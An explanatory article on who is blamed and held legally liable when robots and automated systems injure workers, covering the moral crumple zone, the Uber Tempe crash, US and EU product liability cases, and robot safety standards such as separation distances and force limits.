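More importantly, a blame rating has no consequences. A participant could give the robot the highest score and still think the company should fire the operator. In a press release from NC State University, Gillan asks whether employers want robots that people can blame for errors, since this might make it harder to hold employees accountable. It might also make it harder to hold the employer accountable, because blaming the robot leaves out who decided to use it there.

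### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can, without anyone planning it, absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology instead of the person.

She developed the idea from earlier accidents with automation, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get in because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they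 relied on the level in a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made it worse, but managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Managers had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves, and the control room's design had given the operators misleading information. Elish makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. The plane's speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots used to flying with automation stalled the aircraft.

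Many people control a system like this, often years apart. Designers choose what the operator can see, managers decide when to stop for repairs, and regulators decide how closely to inspect. By the time of the accident, their decisions can look like fixed features of the plant. The operator acts last, when everyone is paying attention. Early news coverage of Three Mile Island also drew on press releases from the plant's management and the nuclear regulator, which both had something to lose from a wider inquiry.

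Elish's cases show that operators can take too much of the blame, but not how often they do, because she chose accidents that illustrate her point. Researchers could ask experts to rate how much control each party had in a large sample of accidents, without telling them whom the press or courts blamed. If operators usually got no more blame than their control warranted, the moral crumple zone would be an occasional injustice rather than a general pattern. Even Three Mile Island is a mixed example, because the presidential commission emphasised human failures but also described systemic problems, and the sociologist Charles Perrow, in his classic account, attributed the accident to the plant's complexity.

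The experiments give Elish's claim mixed support. In the study of shared control in cars, people blamed the machine less when a human was involved, as she would expect. But McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that people blamed drivers more than users of autonomous vehicles, and redirected blame to others as the human became less involved. Participants seem to have adjusted blame to the person's role, which Elish says often doesn't happen. Still, her claim is mostly about the press, companies and courts, and a worker can become a crumple zone even if most of the public would have blamed the machine.

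### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 70 kilometres an hour, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The employee had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

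| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| Over the next four seconds | The software changed its classification several times |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, but delayed its response for one second |
| 0.2 seconds before | The car began to slow down and sounded a warning |
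| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

The software never correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the investigators' account in Bus & Motorcoach News. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Each time the software reclassified her, it predicted her path without using her earlier movements. It could therefore track her for several seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road.

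Uber had built in the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software only slowed the car gently and sounded the warning. Volvo's automatic emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

According to Uber, the system relied on an attentive operator to step in. The company had put two people in each car but removed the second a few months before the crash. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers rarely checked whether operators were watching the road. On the night of the crash, the footage showed her looking down for long periods towards where she had put her phone. Police found that the phone had been streaming a television programme.

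In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Did the operator deserve the blame?

The operator's most important task was watching the road. She only needed to look up and brake, not understand the software. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described doesn't excuse her either, because she had been driving for only 19 minutes and chose to look at her phone.

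On the other hand, Uber had designed a job in which someone was likely to make that choice sooner or later. An operator who glances at her phone on many uneventful trips learns that nothing happens when she does. With no second person in the car and few checks by managers, nobody was likely to correct the habit. Uber could have kept the second operator or installed a device that sounds an alarm when the driver looks away, and it did both after the crash.

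Both arguments seem largely right, because blaming Uber more doesn't require blaming the operator less. She also had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were working from misleading instruments, while she could have seen the danger by looking through the windscreen. She is therefore a poor example of a moral crumple zone, if that means a person who takes the blame for something they could hardly have prevented.

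The case fits Elish's idea better when we look at who was punished. The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber did face consequences, since it had to suspend its road tests and later sold its self-driving division. But only the operator was convicted of a crime, and no individual who approved the software or the staffing was prosecuted. One reason may be that a jury can easily understand a video of someone looking at her phone, whereas it is much harder to prove that a particular manager's decision was criminal.

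### Blame and reporting

After the crash, Uber changed its software extensively. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If Uber's own estimate is roughly right, an investigation that looked only at the operator's phone use would have missed some of the most useful lessons from the accident.

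Blame can also stop a company from hearing about problems. Most of what managers know about near misses comes from the people involved, who have little reason to report one if they expect to be punished. The best evidence for this comes from healthcare. A review of research on nurses found that a culture of blame made them less willing to report errors. In a 2018 survey of 7,887 doctors in the UK, 55 per cent worried that they might be unfairly blamed for errors caused by pressures and failings in the system, and 49 per cent said they practised defensively.

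The same thing could easily happen with robots. In the invented warehouse accident, a remote supervisor restarted a robot that then hit a packer near a blind corner. If the company fired the supervisor, her colleagues would probably become more careful about restarting robots. They might also stop reporting restarts that nearly went wrong, and those reports are how the company would find out about the pallets blocking the robot's view.

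Aviation has tried to solve this by protecting people who report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional, non-criminal violations that they report in time. European aviation rules promote a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes but remain accountable for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

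An employer with robots could adopt the same approach, but someone would still have to decide which mistakes are honest. A common test is whether another worker with the same training would probably have done the same thing in that situation. The supervisor who restarted the robot after seeing an empty aisle would pass easily. The Uber operator would probably fail, unless many of her colleagues also looked at their phones. If they did, the habit would still be unsafe, but replacing her would not fix the problem.

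Blaming the robot can also cut an investigation short. If a company records an accident as a "robot error" and restarts the machine, nobody has to ask who set its speed or approved its last update. If a company's records show that most investigations end with retraining the operator or finding a fault in the robot, the company is probably not asking enough about the decisions that put the two together.

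## Who is legally liable when a robot injures a worker?

In the United States, an employer usually has to compensate an injured worker through its insurance even if nobody was at fault. In return, the worker usually can't sue the employer. To recover more, she has to sue another company, such as the robot's manufacturer or the integrator, and typically has to show that its product was defective. New rules in the European Union will make defects easier to prove, particularly in software. In both places, the company that decided how people and robots would work together can be the hardest to sue.

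### Workers' compensation

Before American states introduced workers' compensation, mostly in the 1910s, an injured worker had to prove that her employer had been negligent. She often lost, because the employer could argue that she had accepted the risks of the job or that a colleague had caused the accident. Under workers' compensation, she gives up the right to sue her employer and gets more certain but limited benefits. These usually cover medical treatment and about two thirds of lost wages, up to a maximum, but not pain and suffering.

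The picker whose collarbone broke when a humanoid dropped a box on her would have a simple claim. She was injured while doing her job, so the insurer would have to pay even if the supplier, the integrator and the site manager had all taken reasonable care. An injured worker can therefore be compensated even when there is a responsibility gap.

The bar on suing the employer has narrow exceptions. In Michigan, a worker can sue if the employer deliberately injured her, or knew that an injury was certain to occur and wilfully disregarded that knowledge. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough. The bar generally also protects colleagues, so the picker couldn't sue the site manager for installing the update without testing it in an empty aisle.

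An injured worker can still sue companies that don't employ her, so her options depend on who employs the people running the robots. If the remote supervisor in the packer's accident worked for the warehouse, the packer could claim only workers' compensation. She could sue for negligence if the supervisor worked for a company that rents out robots, even though the supervisor would have restarted the robot for the same reason.

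If she wins, she may not keep all the money, because in most states the employer's insurer can claim back what it has paid her.

### Three claims about a defective product

Claims against a robot's maker usually fall under product liability, the law on harm caused by defective products. In many states this liability can be strict, meaning the injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. In Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026), the law firm Foley Hoag describes three claims that state laws generally allow.

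A unit has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, for instance because someone miswired a sensor. Alleging such a defect would not help the picker, since her robot was built as intended and ran the same software as 499 others.

A design defect makes the whole model unsafe. Under one test, courts consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under another, they weigh the design's risks against its benefits, in light of a feasible, safer alternative. The picker could argue that the robot should have waited until nobody was below the shelf. She would probably need an expert to show that waiting was feasible and wouldn't have made the robot too slow to be useful. The software supplier would reply that its update had halved the number of dropped boxes, but that doesn't answer her argument, because the robot could have had the new grip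 and also waited.

Failure to warn means the manufacturer knew or should have known of a risk and didn't communicate it adequately. The supplier described its update only as "improved handling" and didn't mention that it hadn't tested the new grip on boxes wrapped in plastic film. Foley Hoag says that warnings about robots have to reach bystanders as well as purchasers and supervisors. But a warning to the picker would have done little to protect her, because her job was to crouch under that shelf. Her better argument is that the site manager would have postponed the update if he had known the grip was untested on those boxes.

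### Software that learns, robots for rent

In an article about home humanoids republished by Mondaq, a litigator argues that none of the three claims fits a robot that keeps learning after its sale. If the robot's behaviour changes in the customer's home, it is unclear which design the injured person should challenge.

This problem applies to machines that learn as they work, but the picker's robot doesn't learn, so an expert could test the exact version that dropped the box. The more practical difficulty is getting hold of that version. The litigator points out that an injured person's lawyers would need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the version of the AI model running at the time. They might also need forensic engineers to work out which company's component had failed.

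Renting out robots as a service also complicates liability, because American courts traditionally applied strict liability to products but judged services by whether the provider had been negligent. A rented humanoid is clearly a physical product, but the company that rents it out also supplies monitoring, maintenance and software updates. If a court treated the Sunday-night update as a service, the picker would have to prove that the supplier had been careless, not just that the new grip was defective.

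Courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2022, the law firm Faegre Drinker wrote in *Software Liability* that courts had largely found it isn't. In 2026, Foley Hoag wrote that courts are increasingly willing to apply product liability to software and AI. One of its examples is a $329 million jury verdict against Tesla in 2025 over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. That is weak evidence for the trend, because a car is a product whether or not its software is. Both firms advise companies on these risks, which gives them a reason to emphasise how quickly the law is changing.

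### Robert Williams

In January 1979, Robert Williams was working at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where one-ton robotic carts moved castings on and off five-storey storage racks. Williams climbed to the third level to investigate a malfunction, and a cart struck him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987).

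His widow, Sandra Williams, couldn't sue Ford for negligence because Ford was his employer. She sued four other companies, including Litton Systems, which had designed and built the storage system. She alleged that Litton had designed the system negligently and failed to warn her husband of foreseeable dangers. In 1983, a jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty, roughly a promise that a product is fit for its purpose, and awarded $10 million. Litton then settled for a smaller sum without admitting wrongdoing.

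Litton also sought reimbursement from Ford, alleging that Ford had promised to train its employees and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on, and had done neither for Williams. If this was true, Ford had at least as much control over the accident as Litton did.

Ford still didn't have to reimburse Litton. Almost eleven years after Williams died, Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court that promising to train workers does not commit an employer to pay damages if the training doesn't happen. A manufacturer accused of its own negligence could recover from the employer only if their contract expressly said so. Litton couldn't make Ford pay a share of the damages under the general law either, because the bar on suing employers covered that claim.

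The lesson for a company selling robots is to write reimbursement into the contract. Foley Hoag today similarly recommends that agreements specify who reimburses whom after an injury and who gets access to the data.

Michigan and some other states have since protected manufacturers in another way, by letting juries assign part of the fault to the employer, even though the worker can't sue it. Suppose a worker's losses are one million dollars, and the jury finds the integrator 40 per cent at fault, the employer 50 per cent and the worker 10 per cent. She can collect 400,000 dollars from the integrator, but she gets nothing for the employer's half except any workers' compensation she receives. This is fairer to the integrator than the result in Litton's case, but at the worker's expense.

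### Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan company that makes car parts. On 7 July 2015, she went to fix a fault on a line that made trailer hitches. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, federal judge Hala Jarbou (2021) described what both sides thought had most likely happened.

The line had six enclosed zones separated by walls that moved up and down. Robots in a loading zone placed parts in fixtures in the next zone, where other robots welded them. A robot in a third zone then reached over a lowered wall and took the welded parts away to cool. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button outside its door. This stopped the robots in that zone and normally raised its walls, while the rest of the line kept running.

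The cooling robot had failed to pick up a misaligned part and was lying across the wall. Holbrook entered the cooling zone and needed to guide the robot with a wired control panel from the welding zone. Under the safety procedure, she should have left and entered the welding zone through its door, but she climbed over the lowered wall instead. Because nobody had opened the welding zone's door, the zone's power stayed on and the wall on the loading side stayed down.

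After she moved the cooling robot out of the way, a sensor apparently registered a fixture as empty although it still held a part. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this error. A robot from the loading zone reached in with the next part and crushed her head.

Within hours, the line had been reprogrammed so that opening any door shut down all the zones involved in the accident. The quick change suggests that a safer design was feasible, but it doesn't prove that the original was defective. US federal courts generally don't allow later safety improvements as proof of a defect, partly so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. Lawyers can use an improvement to show that it was feasible if the other side disputes that.

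Ventra stopped paying workers' compensation to her husband, William Holbrook, in April 2016, arguing that she had been acting outside the scope of her employment when she died. He filed a complaint, and Ventra settled for $125,000, according to Jarbou's November 2020 opinion in the same case. Workers' compensation doesn't depend on fault, but an employer can still dispute whether someone was doing her job.

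In 2017, he sued the companies that he believed had designed, built or installed the line.

| Company | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ventra Ionia | Employer | Paid 125,000 dollars in workers' compensation; not a defendant |
| A robot manufacturer | Had no machines involved in the accident | Dismissed in August 2019 |
| FANUC | Made the robots | Left the case by agreement in June 2021 |
| Flex-N-Gate | Affiliate of Ventra that bought the robots and ordered the line | Dismissed in September 2021 |
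| Prodomax | Integrator that designed, built and installed the line | Still faced product liability claims after September 2021 |

An injured person may have to sue several companies at first because she can't yet tell which of them did what. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* shows that removing a robot manufacturer from the lawsuit took more than two years, even though its machines weren't involved.

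William Holbrook's negligence claim concerned the program that controlled which zones shut down when a door opened. Lawyers for injured people often want courts to treat software as a product, but Holbrook argued that the program was not one. The distinction matters because Michigan caps damages for losses such as suffering and grief in product cases, but not in ordinary negligence cases. The cap for a death is 500,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation.

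Jarbou rejected his argument. Michigan law counts every component of a product as a product, and without the program the robots would not have moved. She also reasoned that a program which determines how an assembly line works is part of the line's design, even if someone writes it after the equipment is in place. William Holbrook could therefore challenge the program only through a product liability claim. Faegre Drinker called the decision a possible outlier. The decision's reasoning should apply easily to software that controls a robot, but less easily to software supplied on its own.

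The ruling let Flex-N-Gate leave the case. The plaintiff couldn't sue it for negligence because his complaint about the program had to be a product claim, and he couldn't bring a product claim because both sides now agreed that Flex-N-Gate was neither the manufacturer nor a seller. According to his lawyers, its employees had helped test the equipment and had taken part in its final acceptance. A company can apparently order a robotic line, buy the robots and help approve the result without being liable under either theory.

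Prodomax argued that it wasn't liable because Wanda Holbrook had misused the line. Her husband accepted that climbing the wall was misuse, but under Michigan law misuse protects a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Prodomax's own engineering manager had said that the walls were there to stop people from passing between zones in this way. The lowered wall was only 94 centimetres higher than a platform in front of it. Jarbou let the product claims continue after concluding that Prodomax had foreseen the danger.

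This part of the ruling makes it harder to use a worker as a moral crumple zone. Everyone agreed that Wanda Holbrook had broken the safety rules, but the judge still asked what the integrator had expected workers to do. The judge did not find the line defective, and said it might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. Six years after the accident, no court had decided whether Prodomax was liable.

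### The European Union's new rules

A 1985 EU directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, into national law. Until a state has done so, a worker there can't rely directly on the new directive against a private manufacturer. The new rules cover only products that go on the market after that date. Because industrial robots often stay in use for years, the old rules will apply to many accidents well into the 2030s.

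The directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and even if the customer pays for it as a service. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The picker could claim against both the humanoid's manufacturer and the supplier of a defective grip policy. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer instead.

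Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. Under the new directive, it can't use that defence if the defect comes from software or an update under its control, or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a robot outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. This could include an integrator or an employer.

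When judging whether a robot is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on the market. The directive's introductory text states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and this behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer would struggle to argue, as Matthias's version of the responsibility gap might suggest, that the robot's own learning had broken the link between its design and the accident. A manufacturer can still generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence.

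### Proving a defect in Europe

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury. The directive gives her two kinds of help.

She can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence if she first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. For the picker, photographs of the box and a colleague's statement that the robot had fumbled another one on Monday might be enough. The court could then order the supplier to hand over its test results and the robot's logs. The court can also limit disclosure to what is necessary, protect trade secrets, and require the company to present complicated evidence in an understandable form.

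In some situations, the court must also presume that the product was defective:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to provide.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction causes the injury during reasonably foreseeable use.

The picker could argue that dropping a box is an obvious malfunction. The supplier might reply that one drop in 100,000 is normal for this robot, but a court may not accept that defence, because it amounts to admitting that the robot regularly drops boxes near people.

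A further rule applies when complex technology makes proof excessively difficult. Suppose the supplier discloses everything, but nobody can explain why the policy produced such a loose grip. If the picker could not prove that there was a defect, or that it caused her injury, she would then need to show only that this was likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence. National courts will have to decide what makes proof "excessively" difficult, and they may disagree.

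These rules would have been useful to someone in William Holbrook's position, but US courts already allow extensive discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions. The directive will probably make a bigger difference in European countries where claimants have had little access to a company's internal records.

It also won't remove the protection from lawsuits that some countries give employers. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance pays injured workers, who generally can't sue their employer unless it caused the accident intentionally. A picker in Germany could sue the robot's manufacturer under the new rules but still couldn't sue the warehouse for ordinary negligence.

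### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped claimants prove fault, including fault by companies that used an AI system but didn't make it. Courts would have been able to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did.

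In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most to people injured by someone else's robot. For example, a delivery driver might walk into a warehouse and be hit by a mobile robot because the manager has let pallets block its scanner. The new product rules wouldn't help him because the robot isn't defective. He may be able to sue the warehouse, since it doesn't employ him, but he would have to prove that it was negligent under national law without the proposed presumption.

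### Fines and prison

Unlike compensation, which is meant to help the injured person, penalties are meant to punish employers and deter others. In the United States, fines for safety violations are often small compared with the cost of a factory line. Michigan's regulators proposed a $7,000 fine after Wanda Holbrook's death, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan Company Fined In Employee's Death By Robot* (2016). State inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine.

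Criminal cases are possible but rare. Under federal law, an employer commits a crime if it wilfully violates a safety standard and a worker dies as a result. The maximum prison sentence for a first offence is six months. The Alabama car-parts company whose robot fatally injured a 20-year-old operator in 2016 pleaded guilty to this crime in 2020. It had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to the operator's estate, but no manager went to prison.

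South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, is much harsher. The people in charge of a business face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to one billion won, roughly 700,000 dollars, if their failure to meet their safety duties causes a worker's death. The company itself can be fined up to five billion won. In December 2023, the country's Supreme Court upheld a one-year prison sentence for the head of a steel company after a falling steel plate killed a subcontractor's worker.

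The Act applies to senior executives because they control budgets and staffing. An executive doesn't have to understand how a robot grips a box, but must make sure that the company has a working system for finding and correcting hazards. This addresses a weakness in the Uber case, where only the operator was convicted although other people had decided how she would work. But the threat of prison may also lead executives to spend money on paperwork that protects them in court, or to appoint a safety chief who has the title but not the budget. That person could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for hazards they didn't have the money to fix.

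We don't know how well the Act would prevent robot accidents in particular, since they make up a small share of workplace deaths. Researchers could study its general effect by comparing workplaces with just over and just under 50 employees, because the smaller ones were exempt until January 2024.

### Could a robot be liable itself?

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. A legal person doesn't have to be conscious or human. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property and be sued.

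The proposal was attractive because it could simplify the picker's claim. She has at least four companies to consider, and each could blame another. If the robot were a legal person with its own insurance, she could claim against the robot and leave the companies to dispute who should pay.

The main objection to making robots liable as legal persons is that a robot has only the money someone gives it. Suppose a company puts 50,000 euros into a robot's account, and the robot causes an injury that costs 800,000 euros. If the robot alone is liable, the injured worker cannot recover the remaining 750,000 euros, while the company keeps the profits from the robot's work. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant also warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use robots as legal persons to shield themselves from liability. In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law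 and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal.

Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring enough insurance for every robot, but then they wouldn't need to make the robot a person, because they could require its owner or manufacturer to buy the insurance, as they do for cars. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

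### Where an injured worker would still struggle

Lawsuits are worthwhile mainly for serious injuries, and most of the Ohio claims that Suresh and colleagues studied were for minor ones. Hiring an expert to examine a robot's software could easily cost more than a worker with a minor injury would recover. She would take workers' compensation instead, and because the insurer doesn't need to know who was at fault, nobody may ever investigate why the robot hit her.

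A worker injured by the pace of the job has an even weaker case against the manufacturer. If robots deliver shelves so quickly that a picker strains her wrist, they may be working as designed. She usually can't sue her employer, even though it chose the pace. She might also struggle to get workers' compensation, because an insurer can argue that a strain that develops over months came from something outside work.

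Some robots will injure people without being defective. If the humanoid's grip were as good as current technology allowed and no reasonable precaution would have helped, the picker could lose a design-defect claim under American law, even though everyone expected the robot to drop a few boxes. Workers' compensation would still cover her treatment and part of her wages, but not her pain. If she were self-employed, she might get nothing.

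An injured worker may struggle to get evidence even when her case is strong. The robot's logs usually belong to companies she may want to sue, and the software may have changed by the time she finds a lawyer. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but only if the company has kept them, which is one reason to require data recorders in robots.

An injured worker may receive compensation without learning what caused her accident. Companies often settle before a court decides what went wrong, and the settlement may require both sides to keep the details secret. Settling can make sense for a worker who needs the money and can't wait years for a trial. But her colleagues may still be working beside the same model of robot, and they may never find out what its maker learned from her accident.

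## How is a robot kept from hurting someone who comes close?

A person who steps in front of a moving robot rarely has time to press a stop button, so engineers have to build protection into the machine and the workplace. For robots that stay upright without power, the two established methods are to make the robot stop before it reaches anyone or to make it too gentle to injure the people it touches. Both methods work less well for legged humanoids, because stopping abruptly can make them fall over.

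### The order of protective measures

Safety engineers choose protective measures in a set order. They first try to remove the hazard by changing the machine or the job. If a hazard remains, they put up fences or install sensors that stop the machine when someone comes near. Last, they use warnings, instructions and training to address any remaining risk.

The warehouse where a humanoid dropped a box on a picker could have removed the hazard by keeping film-wrapped boxes on low shelves. It could also have guarded against the hazard with a sensor that kept the robot from lifting until the space below was clear. Telling pickers to look up before crouching would have been the cheapest measure, but it would have worked only if every picker remembered to do it, even after months in which nothing fell.

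The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers all three steps. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2025 edition explicitly covers hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse. An integrator following it would have to consider that a technician might climb over a low wall between two zones, as Wanda Holbrook did. The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder could defeat a robot's protection by raising its speed limit over the network. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the part for robot manufacturers now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few.

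### Protective stops and emergency stops

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a work cell they built at Siemens. A small humanoid, the Unitree G1, picks up one-inch cubes and puts them down along a conveyor. The conveyor blocks most of the cell's sides, and a light curtain, a row of light beams, covers the open side. Breaking a beam triggers a protective stop. The cell also has an emergency stop button, but under the relevant standards it only supplements the layout and the light curtain, so the cell should be safe even if nobody presses it.

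After either kind of stop, the robot stays still until someone has dealt with the cause and acknowledged the stop on a screen. The driverless forklift that killed a dock coordinator in 2015 had no such safeguard, at least for the stop involved in the accident. A manual reset is not always enough, because the person doing it may not know that someone is inside the robot's cell, as in the accident that killed an 18-year-old in 2024. Whoever resets the robot needs a clear view of the whole cell, or sensors that detect anyone still in it.

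### Keeping a safe distance

An integrator can often choose among several ways to protect people from a robot. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* discusses a robot that fastens collars onto aircraft fuselages. The robot could work behind a fence, in an area monitored by fixed sensors, or inside a safety zone that changes as the robot moves.

The last two options use speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops depending on how close people are. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a simple version where the robot runs at full speed while a person is in a green area, slows down when they enter a yellow one, and stops when they enter a red one.

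The size of these areas depends on the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards her at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then brakes evenly to a stop over another 0.4 seconds.

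| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 m |
| C | How far part of the body can enter the monitored area before the sensors detect it | 0.3 m together with Zd and Zr |
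| Zd | Possible error in the person's measured position | Included above |
| Zr | Possible error in the robot's measured position | Included above |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.4 m |

The braking distance is calculated from half the robot's speed because that is its average speed as it slows evenly to a halt. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) makes the same assumption, but notes that the calculation would normally use the robot's maximum speed. Using the maximum speed would add 0.2 metres here.

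More than half of the 1.4 metres comes from the person's walking. A slower robot covers less ground before stopping and also stops sooner, so the person has less time to approach. At 0.5 metres per second, with equally strong brakes, the robot stops in 0.2 seconds and the distance falls to 0.88 metres.

We can apply the same arithmetic to the invented accident in which a mobile robot hit a packer at a blind corner, although the formula was written for robot arms and other standards cover wheeled robots. With the brakes and sensors from the example, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would need about two metres, but the packer stepped out only one metre away. The robot would have had to approach the corner at about 0.6 metres per second, unless someone had moved the pallets.

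The calculated distance can be too short if an assumption is wrong. If sensors don't measure a person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). Someone running at 3 metres per second would need 2.1 metres in the first example instead of 1.4. The same survey gives a distance of only 0.236 metres for an industrial arm moving at 5 metres per second. This figure leaves out C and the uncertainty about the person's position, and it depends on the arm stopping within 5 centimetres. But the survey gives a stopping time of a tenth of a second, and an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in that time travels 25 centimetres, which would bring the total to about 0.44 metres.

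### Limiting force

Keeping a distance is impractical when a person and a robot have to handle the same workpiece. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes the alternative, power and force limiting, which allows contact but limits the force and pressure on the person.

Engineers turn the force limit into a speed limit, an approach outlined in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). They treat the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. If F is the highest permitted force and k is the stiffness of that part of the body, it can absorb an energy of F²/2k before the force exceeds the limit. The energy of the impact is ½mv², where v is the speed of the robot relative to the person and m combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Setting the two equal gives the highest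 permitted speed:

v = F / √(mk)

A heavier robot must therefore move more slowly. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested impacts with masses of 6.5 and 16.5 kilograms, both roughly in the range of a collaborative robot. If the body part can't move away, the formula implies that the heavier robot must move about 37 per cent more slowly than the lighter one to stay within the same limit.

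### How much force is too much?

ISO/TS 15066 requires that unintended contact with a robot not go beyond the onset of pain. It sets limits for 29 places on the body, but many of these limits had a weak basis. According to Behrens and colleagues, the pressure limits came from a study of 100 people, while the limits for blunt contact were preliminary estimates from the literature.

To get better figures on how much contact causes pain, researchers tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. For pinching, a hand-cranked device slowly pressed a small block against the skin until the volunteer felt slight pain and released it with a switch. For impacts, a pendulum hit the volunteer a little faster each time until it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles just before an impact. Doctors ruled out tests on the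 neck muscle because of the nerves nearby.

Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so the researchers built a model that calculates limits for a mixed workforce. An employer or standards committee using such a model still has to choose what percentage of workers to protect from pain. Data from men alone could give the wrong limit for many workers. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), for example, tested only 40 healthy men in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*.

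People can typically take about twice as much force in a brief impact as when a robot pinches or clamps them, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*. If a robot pushes someone's hand against a table, the hand can't move away as it could in open space. Moving the table may therefore improve safety more than making the robot gentler.

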